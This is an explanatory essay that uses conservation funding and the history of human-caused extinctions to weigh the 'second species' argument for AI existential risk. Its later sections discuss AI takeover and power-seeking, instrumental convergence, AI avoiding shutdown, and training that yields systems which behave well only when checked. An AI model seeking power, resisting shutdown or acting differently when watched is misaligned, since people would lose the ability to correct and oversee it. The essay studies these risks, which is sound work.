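In 2025 Benoit Guénard and colleagues analysed about 14,600 conservation projects worth nearly $2 billion over 25 years. Vertebrates received 83% of the money, and plants and invertebrates about 7% each. Only about 6% of threatened species received any support, while 29% of the money went to species classed as Least Concern. Large species make up about a third of mammal species but received 86% of the funding for mammals.

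The Associated Press reported in 2023 that about half of the roughly $1.2 billion the US government spent each year on endangered species went to salmon and steelhead trout, which people catch and eat. In 2020 the Virginia fringed mountain snail received $100.

These imbalances are sometimes reasonable. Money spent on a gorilla's forest also protects its frogs and beetles, and large animals generally need more land and more guards. But a snail or plant that lives outside any famous animal's range doesn't benefit from that spending.

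In 2012, Donal McCarthy and colleagues estimated the cost of moving every known threatened species at least one Red List category closer to safety. For birds, they found that funding at the time covered only 12% of the need. In 2020, Andrew Deutz and colleagues estimated the cost of halting the wider loss of nature, including changing how people farm and fish.

| Annual cost or spending | US$ billion | Estimate |
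|---|---|---|
| Lowering the risk for all known threatened species | 3.4–4.8 | McCarthy and colleagues |
| Protecting and managing the most important sites on land | 76 | McCarthy and colleagues |
| Actual spending on biodiversity, 2019 | 124–143 | Deutz and colleagues |
| Spending needed by 2030 to halt the loss of nature | 722–967 | Deutz and colleagues |
| Subsidies that harm nature, 2019 | 274–542 | Deutz and colleagues |

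The world already spends more on biodiversity than McCarthy's team estimated the important sites needed, but much of that money goes to other purposes or stays in rich countries with few threatened species. The estimates depend on rough assumptions about land prices and staff costs. But even if saving most threatened species cost ten times the first estimate, it would cost less than governments spend on subsidies that harm nature.

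### Concern or convenience?

An optimist could say that people care more about other species as they learn more and grow richer. Recordings of humpback songs helped win public support for whales in the 1970s, and no earlier society tried to save species across the whole planet. Friederike Bolam and colleagues estimated in 2021 that conservation had prevented 28 to 48 bird and mammal extinctions since 1993. More than 200 rangers have died protecting Virunga National Park in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

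Protecting a species doesn't require great wealth, either. In 2025 Yadvendradev Jhala and colleagues reported that the area tigers occupy in India had grown by 30% in two decades, and that about 60 million people shared part of it with them. But tigers tended to be absent from places with armed conflict and severe poverty, so some prosperity and peace seem to help.

Wealth also lets people move the damage elsewhere. Alex Wiebe and David Wilcove calculated in 2025 that imports by 24 rich countries caused 13% of the worldwide loss of range among vertebrates that depend on forests. On average, these countries did 15 times as much harm abroad as at home. Europe may therefore have been able to abandon farmland partly because forests were cleared in other countries.

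Small, poorer societies have sometimes done little harm to the species they hunted, even without a conservation movement. The New Republic reports that Indigenous hunters around the Bering Strait killed roughly 100 bowhead whales a year from a population of 20,000, while commercial ships took hundreds or thousands in a season. The Indigenous hunters regarded whales as part of their social world. They also had no distant market to supply, so it's hard to tell how much of their restraint came from respect.

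More of the evidence fits the pessimistic view that concern for other species comes late, favours a few of them and lasts only while it requires little sacrifice. Humpbacks and bison got effective help only after people had nearly wiped them out. People have learned more about how chickens suffer, but the number killed has still risen more than tenfold. The EU did ban the barest cages for laying hens from 2012, but it could do so without giving up cheap eggs.

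Low cost can't explain which species people choose to help. People pay to have every group of gorillas followed through the forest all day, although guarding a rare snail would almost certainly cost less.

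## What do these cases suggest about the behaviour of capable agents?

The survival of mountain gorillas now depends more on park budgets, tourists and armies than on anything the gorillas do. Some researchers fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day put humans in the same position. They argue that humans control the fate of other animals because humans are more capable, so AI that became more capable than humans could control the fate of humans (the "second species argument").

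### The argument and its versions

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets the argument out in three steps. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.)

1. Humans dominate other animals, and have driven some of them extinct, mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. If another "species" with better abilities appears, it will take control of the future from humans, and little of what could have made that future good will remain.
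3. AI will be that species.

The second step combines the claim that humans would lose control to a more capable agent with the claim that the future would then lose its value. Humans might lose control and still live well, as many pet dogs do. The future loses its value only if the new agent also wants something very different from what people want. Longer versions of the argument include reasons to think it would.

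In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) traces human power to fairly small changes in the size and organisation of the brain, which let people think abstractly, share complex thoughts and build up knowledge over generations. According to the book's summary, humans facing a far more intelligent machine would be like gorillas facing humans, except that humans have the advantage of making the first move.

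The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. In a passage that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes, he asks whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines. Gorillas have already lost in that sense, although they still exist. Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) also compares the arrival of such machines to that of a superior alien civilisation, except that people have some say over AI. Taipei Times (2024) similarly contrasts people, who are developing AI themselves, with gorillas, whose ancestors gave rise to the human line by chance.

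In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) spells out the missing claim about what goals the machines would have. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most kinds of thinking at least as well as people.) The argument has four premises. The first is that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves. The second is that those AIs will pursue large, long-term goals of their own, because training often rewards goal-directed behaviour. The third is that these goals will conflict with human ones by default, because human desires are complex and the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. The fourth is that the AIs will then gain control of humanity's future.

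In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith divides the argument for this risk into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, in brief | Carlsmith's first estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts with great skill | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
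| Making it share human aims is much harder than making it attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power over people and do great damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity has lost nearly all its power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these give about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The history of extinctions bears mainly on the fifth premise, whether the more capable side wins. Even if that history proved that the more capable side always wins, raising the fifth figure from 40% to 100% would bring the total to only about 13%. Most of the remaining doubt is about how people will build AI and what it will try to do, and past extinctions provide little evidence about either.

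In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith reduces the argument to one premise and a conclusion. The premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion is "That's scary." He calls this version very far from airtight but useful when he has only two sentences to explain the risk.

### Is human power a matter of intelligence?

AI Impacts lists three objections to the first step, and evidence from animals bears on all of them. One objection is that more intelligent species don't seem to dominate less intelligent ones in general. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but haven't dominated them. The chytrid fungus is an even better example, since it can't think at all and has wiped out dozens of species of frog.

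This objection defeats any general rule that the cleverer species wins. But supporters of the argument can say that only humans have passed the threshold at which intelligence brings control over other species. Elephants and moths would then both be far below it, so comparing them wouldn't test the claim. However, the claim would rest on a single species, and humans also differ from other animals in their hands, their diet, their language and the way they cooperate. The Neanderthals might have provided a second case, but researchers can't tell whether they were any less intelligent than the people who replaced them.

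The fungus also shows that an agent can be dangerous without being superior to its victims. An AI system that spread quickly and did one harmful thing well could do enormous damage, even if it could not run a civilisation afterwards. This risk differs from the one in the second species argument and requires different precautions.

The second objection is that "cognitive abilities" is too broad a term. A calculator does sums better than any human, but that gives it no power over us. Living minds can also be better at one task without being better at another. In the comparison of young children with chimpanzees, the children did no better at physical puzzles but much better at learning from others. If humans got their power from social learning, a machine that surpassed them only at puzzles wouldn't have the kind of power over humans that humans have over gorillas.

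Ngo's version partly addresses this by focusing on the tasks through which people keep control. But if "capable" means good at gaining control, the claim that the more capable agent gains control is true by definition and doesn't help anyone recognise such an agent in advance. A useful version has to specify the abilities first. Plausible ones include planning over years, inventing technology, persuading people and coordinating large numbers of agents. Researchers can then test whether a particular system has them.

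In discussing another argument for AI risk, AI Impacts raises a related doubt that greater competence may not outweigh other forms of power. Corporations can do things that no individual could, and their aims often differ from human welfare, yet they haven't taken over the world. One explanation is that corporations consist of people. Employees can refuse orders, customers can leave and governments can jail directors. An organisation run by machines would lack some of these restraints, so the example is reassuring only while AI systems still need many human helpers.

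### Could AI have culture too?

AI Impacts' third objection is that human power comes from culture and accumulated tools more than from individual minds. Much of the evidence supports this. Franklin's men starved where Inuit families lived, and the Polar Inuit couldn't recreate the kayaks they had lost. So a single machine, however intelligent, might achieve little without tools, allies or local knowledge.

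But AI systems could also have culture, which makes the objection to the second species argument weaker than it first appears. Bostrom's account already includes the ability to accumulate knowledge over generations. Ngo expects AIs to gain from copying themselves, learning from one another and improving the way people train them.

In Henrich's model, people need a large group to preserve a difficult skill because they copy it imperfectly. A computer program can be copied perfectly, so one copy is enough to preserve a skill. But perfect copies are identical, so none surpasses the original. The skill would improve only if the copies went on to learn different things and then pooled what they had learned, which software could do much faster than people can train apprentices.

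AI systems also start with a large part of human culture, because developers train them on human writing. But writing doesn't include everything people know. Amundsen learned to survive on King William Island from the people who lived there, and much skilled work is still passed from person to person. Human power also depends on mines, power stations and factories, which people run. The cultural account therefore suggests monitoring the whole population of AI systems and the equipment they control, as well as the best system's score.

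Culture could also favour humans. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that humans are powerful because of their technology rather than their intelligence, and that AI is more technology for people to use. On this view, AI systems acting alone would compete against people equipped with other AI systems, whereas gorillas never had humans they could use against other humans. This difference helps people only if their own systems are reliable and don't side with the ones acting alone.

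### Cooperate, avoid or ignore

Critics who draw on evolutionary biology and game theory accept that AI might become very powerful and have goals that conflict with ours. They doubt that it would therefore destroy or subjugate people, because species with conflicting interests usually settle into one of three relationships that are more peaceful.

Mutual benefit is one reason a capable species can spare a weaker one. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, which the wolves could easily eat. The likely explanation is that the wolves find more rodents near the monkeys and keep other predators away. People could probably wipe out honeybees if they tried hard enough, but instead people breed and house them.

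Another relationship is avoidance. Jellyfish and swimmers can hurt each other, so swimmers generally swim somewhere else. The most common relationship is indifference, since people pay no attention to most species in the sea. The critics suggest that if a few far-sighted plankton had worried thousands of years ago about the rise of humans, they would have been worrying about something unlikely.

The critics' most important claim is that greater capability shouldn't change this pattern. Being more capable makes it easier for an agent to eliminate a rival, but also easier to avoid or cooperate with one, so capability alone is no reason to expect elimination.

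Suppose an agent needs 60 units of effort to avoid a rival for as long as necessary, and 100 to eliminate it. The agent chooses avoidance. If it becomes ten times as capable, the effort needed falls to 6 and 10 units, so it still chooses avoidance.

Now suppose that the rival lives on land worth 20 units to the agent. At first, elimination would leave the agent 80 units worse off and avoidance 60, so it still avoids the rival. Once the agent is ten times as capable, avoidance would leave it 6 units worse off, but elimination would leave it 10 better off. Both options take a tenth of the resources they did before, yet the agent now chooses elimination. The critics' claim therefore holds for jellyfish, since people would gain very little by removing them, but not for animals that live where people want to farm.

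Technology can also make a species easier to remove without making it easier to live with. Helicopters and satellite navigation made it much easier to remove the rats from South Georgia, but didn't make the rats less harmful to the seabirds or easier to tolerate for the people who cared about the birds.

The high cost of catching the last few animals protects only those few. It seems to support the critics, since it explains why cities stop well short of eradicating rats. But in the illustrative campaign against 1,000 rats, the first 900 cost $1 each, and the cost rose only after that. An agent that stopped for the same reason could still kill nine-tenths of humanity, leaving about 800 million people alive.

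A weaker party's ability to fight back can give a stronger one another reason to avoid conflict, as the critics argue, but the history of American predators suggests that it can also give the stronger one a reason to eliminate the weaker. Wolves killed cattle, and ranchers responded by trying to exterminate them. Whether people leave alone an animal that can harm them or try to remove it for good depends on which option has fewer downsides.

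Indifference is the least reassuring of the three. Most of the extinctions people caused were side effects, so a lack of hostility didn't save those species. The critics concede that an indifferent AI could still harm people, depending on its goals. They say an AI absorbed in Go might leave people alone, but one that aimed to reshape the planet would not. Even an AI devoted to Go might try to get more computers, which need land and electricity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a much more pessimistic version of this point in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect a superhuman AI to kill people mainly because it would have other uses for the resources that keep them alive.

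A capable agent's indifference is more dangerous to another species the more their needs overlap. Orangutans are at risk because they live where people want to plant oil palms, whereas plankton have mostly lived where people had nothing to build. Humans use a large share of the world's fertile land, fresh water and energy, so if AI systems ever acquire large needs of their own, humans will be in a position more like the orangutan's.

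Mutual benefit can also leave the weaker side badly off. The critics accept that AI might in effect farm people, but argue that this need not be a catastrophe, since domestic cats seem to have done well. Chickens have done much worse, and the aurochs died out while its domestic descendants, cattle, multiplied. An agent that keeps another for its usefulness has reason to preserve its useful traits but not its freedom.

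### Why people don't trade with ants

When someone suggests that a powerful AI might trade with humans instead of destroying them, a common reply is that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, lead author on AI Impacts' summary, thinks the usual explanation for this, that ants have nothing to offer, is wrong. She points out that ants could clean pipes, look for leaks inside walls, chase off other insects and mend things in tiny spaces, all services that people can't get from them by force.

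She estimates what the cleaning might cost. An ant eats about 2 mg a day, so a colony of a million eats 2 kg, which would cost about $3 in sugar. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass, and if they can strip a 1.5 kg animal in three weeks, the colony moves about 70 g a day. That is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria, which might weigh 50 g. So a colony charging $5 a day could keep the floor clean, whereas a human cleaner in the United States charges about $35 an hour.

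These figures are rough, but her point doesn't depend on them. People don't hire ants because they can't tell them what to do or promise to pay them, and an ant probably couldn't remember a promise anyway. People can't even make a simple bargain with ants, such as giving them a plate of honey in the garden if they leave the kitchen. AI systems and people can talk to each other, so this obstacle wouldn't stop them from trading.

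Grace admits that the comparison is also less comforting in one way, because ants can do many things that people can't, whereas a sufficiently advanced AI might eventually do everything that people can. She expects people to remain useful in some ways for a time after AI becomes very powerful, but not necessarily forever.

Trade can continue even then because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make either 100 parts or 100 meals, while a person can make either one part or five meals. The machine is better at both, but it gives up one part for each meal it makes. If the person trades it five meals for two parts, the machine ends up with three more parts than if it had made those meals itself, and the person gets twice as many parts as they could have made in an hour.

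The argument from comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, but a powerful agent may also be able to take what it wants. If a person's work is worth $20 a day to a machine, but the land and energy that support the person would be worth $50 a day to it, the machine gains more by taking the land and energy. Trade then survives only if something stops the machine from taking them, such as laws, fear of retaliation or concern for the other side. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts could help, because both sides would then have more to gain from peace.

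Horses show what can happen to a useful animal when a cheaper substitute appears. They understood enough human commands to do skilled work, and the United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915. Tractors, lorries and cars replaced most of them, leaving about 3 million by 1960. Owners bred fewer horses without any hostility towards them, and many of those that remained were kept for pleasure riding.

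Human history also shows that communication makes trade possible but isn't enough to make the stronger side choose it. Slave owners could bargain with the people they enslaved but used force instead. Aboriginal Tasmanians numbered several thousand when British colonists arrived in 1803. Violence, disease and forced removal reduced them to a few hundred within about thirty years, although their descendants live in Tasmania today.

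### Which species should count?

Both sides of this dispute rely on history, and their answers depend largely on which species they count. Svenning and colleagues report that 46 of the 57 species (81%) of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more died out, but very few species weighing 1 to 9 kg did. They also give a count for mammals of all sizes over the past 129,000 years, excluding humans, sea mammals and species found only on islands.

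| Typical adult weight | Species | Extinct | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 kg | 3,705 | 27 | 0.7% |
| 1–22 kg | 784 | 25 | 3% |
| 22–45 kg | 86 | 18 | 21% |
| 45–100 kg | 98 | 31 | 32% |
| 100–500 kg | 119 | 65 | 55% |
| 500–1,000 kg | 27 | 15 | 56% |
| 1,000 kg or more | 48 | 40 | 83% |

The sea creatures the critics chose have a much lower extinction rate than the groups of heavier animals in the table. Saban and Wiens list 912 extinctions since about 1500, or about 0.05% of the roughly two million named species. Nobody has checked whether most named species still exist, so the true figure is probably higher. Even so, the estimated chance that a species will die out after meeting humans ranges from well under 1% to more than 80%, depending on which species one counts.

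It would be a mistake to apply the 32% from the row that matches a person's weight. Body mass matters because hunters prefer large animals and large animals breed slowly, and an AI would presumably not hunt people for meat. It makes more sense to compare the features that caused the harm. Humans breed slowly, like the animals that died out, but they are also numerous, widespread and flexible in what they eat, like many of the animals that survived.

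Another possible group is the animals most like us. Around 100,000 years ago, at least four other kinds of hominin were alive, including the Neanderthals and the small people of Flores. All are now extinct, and all seven other species of great ape are threatened with extinction. This group seems the most relevant because its members needed food and land similar to ours. But the group is very small, its species are related, and researchers still disagree about whether modern humans caused the hominin extinctions.

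The length of the encounter matters as well. If the 57 megaherbivores had died out at a steady rate over 50,000 years, the chance *h* that a given species would be lost in any one century would satisfy

(1 − h)^500 = 11/57

which gives a value of about 0.33%. The moa, on the other hand, all disappeared within about two centuries of the settlement of New Zealand. An average taken over the whole late Quaternary therefore says little about how quickly a new and fast-changing agent might act.

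Counting survivors as successes can be misleading too. *Shared fate*, an account of the genetic study of 139 surviving large mammals, reports that the survivors never benefited when their competitors vanished. Most of them declined during the same period as the extinctions. Elephants count as a survival in the table, but people have taken most of their land. For anyone concerned about human control of the future, surviving in that way is closer to failure than to success.

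Most species have not died out after meeting humans, as the critics say, but those that lived on land people wanted, or that were valuable to kill, fared much worse. A single base rate is therefore not enough, and anyone predicting how AI would affect people has to say which of these conditions would apply to them.

### How AI differs from a new species

The clearest difference is that people make AI, or as Carlsmith puts it, "we get to build the aliens". Mastodons had no influence over the character of the first hunters they met. In this respect, domestication is a better comparison than a meeting between wild species. People turned wolves into dogs by breeding the ones that behaved well, and AI developers similarly reward the behaviour they want.

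But selecting for behaviour doesn't always produce the intended result. When pest controllers put poison in glucose to kill cockroaches, they ended up with cockroaches that avoided glucose. Training could similarly produce a system that behaves well whenever people are checking, because they rewarded the good behaviour they observed. Carlsmith warns that AIs will seem human-like partly because developers train them to, and that they may have reasons to seem more human-like than they are. He contrasts this with a man who lived among grizzly bears and treated them as friends until one killed him. A well-mannered AI could encourage people to make the same mistake of treating it as a friend.

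People can also switch AI systems off, at least for now. In a talk that AI Impacts quotes, Bostrom responds by asking why chimpanzees and Neanderthals never found the off switch for humanity. He says that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would do this better. The comparison is imperfect, because people build AI systems and supply their electricity, while chimpanzees did nothing similar for humans. But it does suggest that an off switch is most useful early on, before a system has the ability and opportunity to protect itself.

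AI systems also might not share human motives. Whalers wanted oil and farmers wanted land, but an AI might want neither. Some researchers reply that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gain power and avoid being switched off, an idea they call instrumental convergence. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems of this kind in 2021.

For example, an agent might have to choose between two doors. One leads only to being switched off, and the other leads to a hall from which the agent can reach any one of three further outcomes. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the second door is the better choice three times out of four. An agent with a random goal therefore usually does better by keeping its options open.

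In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to such theorems and applies them to the work of Turner's team and to an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. A weakness in the example is that developers don't choose goals at random, so counting possible goals doesn't show which ones training will produce. If training produced an agent willing to be switched off nine times in ten, the second door would be the better choice only one time in ten.

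Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a similar point in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He doubts that AI systems will inevitably seek power, because they pick up a wide range of human-like motives from their training text rather than a single goal. He still considers dangerous behaviour a serious risk. The reassuring part of his view should be treated with caution, because his company sells AI systems and because human-like motives can be destructive, as when humans wiped out the moa.

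AI systems may not share human kindness, either. People protect gorillas partly out of affection, which probably grew out of feelings that evolved for children and companions. In August 2025 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, and he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. His example shows that the weaker party can fare well if the stronger one cares about it. But mothers' attachment to their own young evolved over millions of years, and people care much more about gorillas than about snails. An AI's concern for people would have to be more dependable than people's concern for animals.

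For now, AI systems depend on people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines, which gives people leverage over them that gorillas never had over humans. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this leverage could weaken without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies take account of people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and customers. If machines took over more of those roles, institutions would have less reason to serve people, even if each step seemed sensible. The decline of working horses fits this account better than any extinction does, because machines took over the horses' work without any conflict.

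An independent AI might also lack a restraint that biology places on humans. People need breathable air, a tolerable climate and crops, so much of the harm they do to nature eventually harms them too, which gives them a selfish reason to stop. A machine that could run without food or oxygen would have less reason to protect either. Cyanobacteria probably poisoned many other microbes with oxygen but were unharmed themselves, so the damage did not restrain them.
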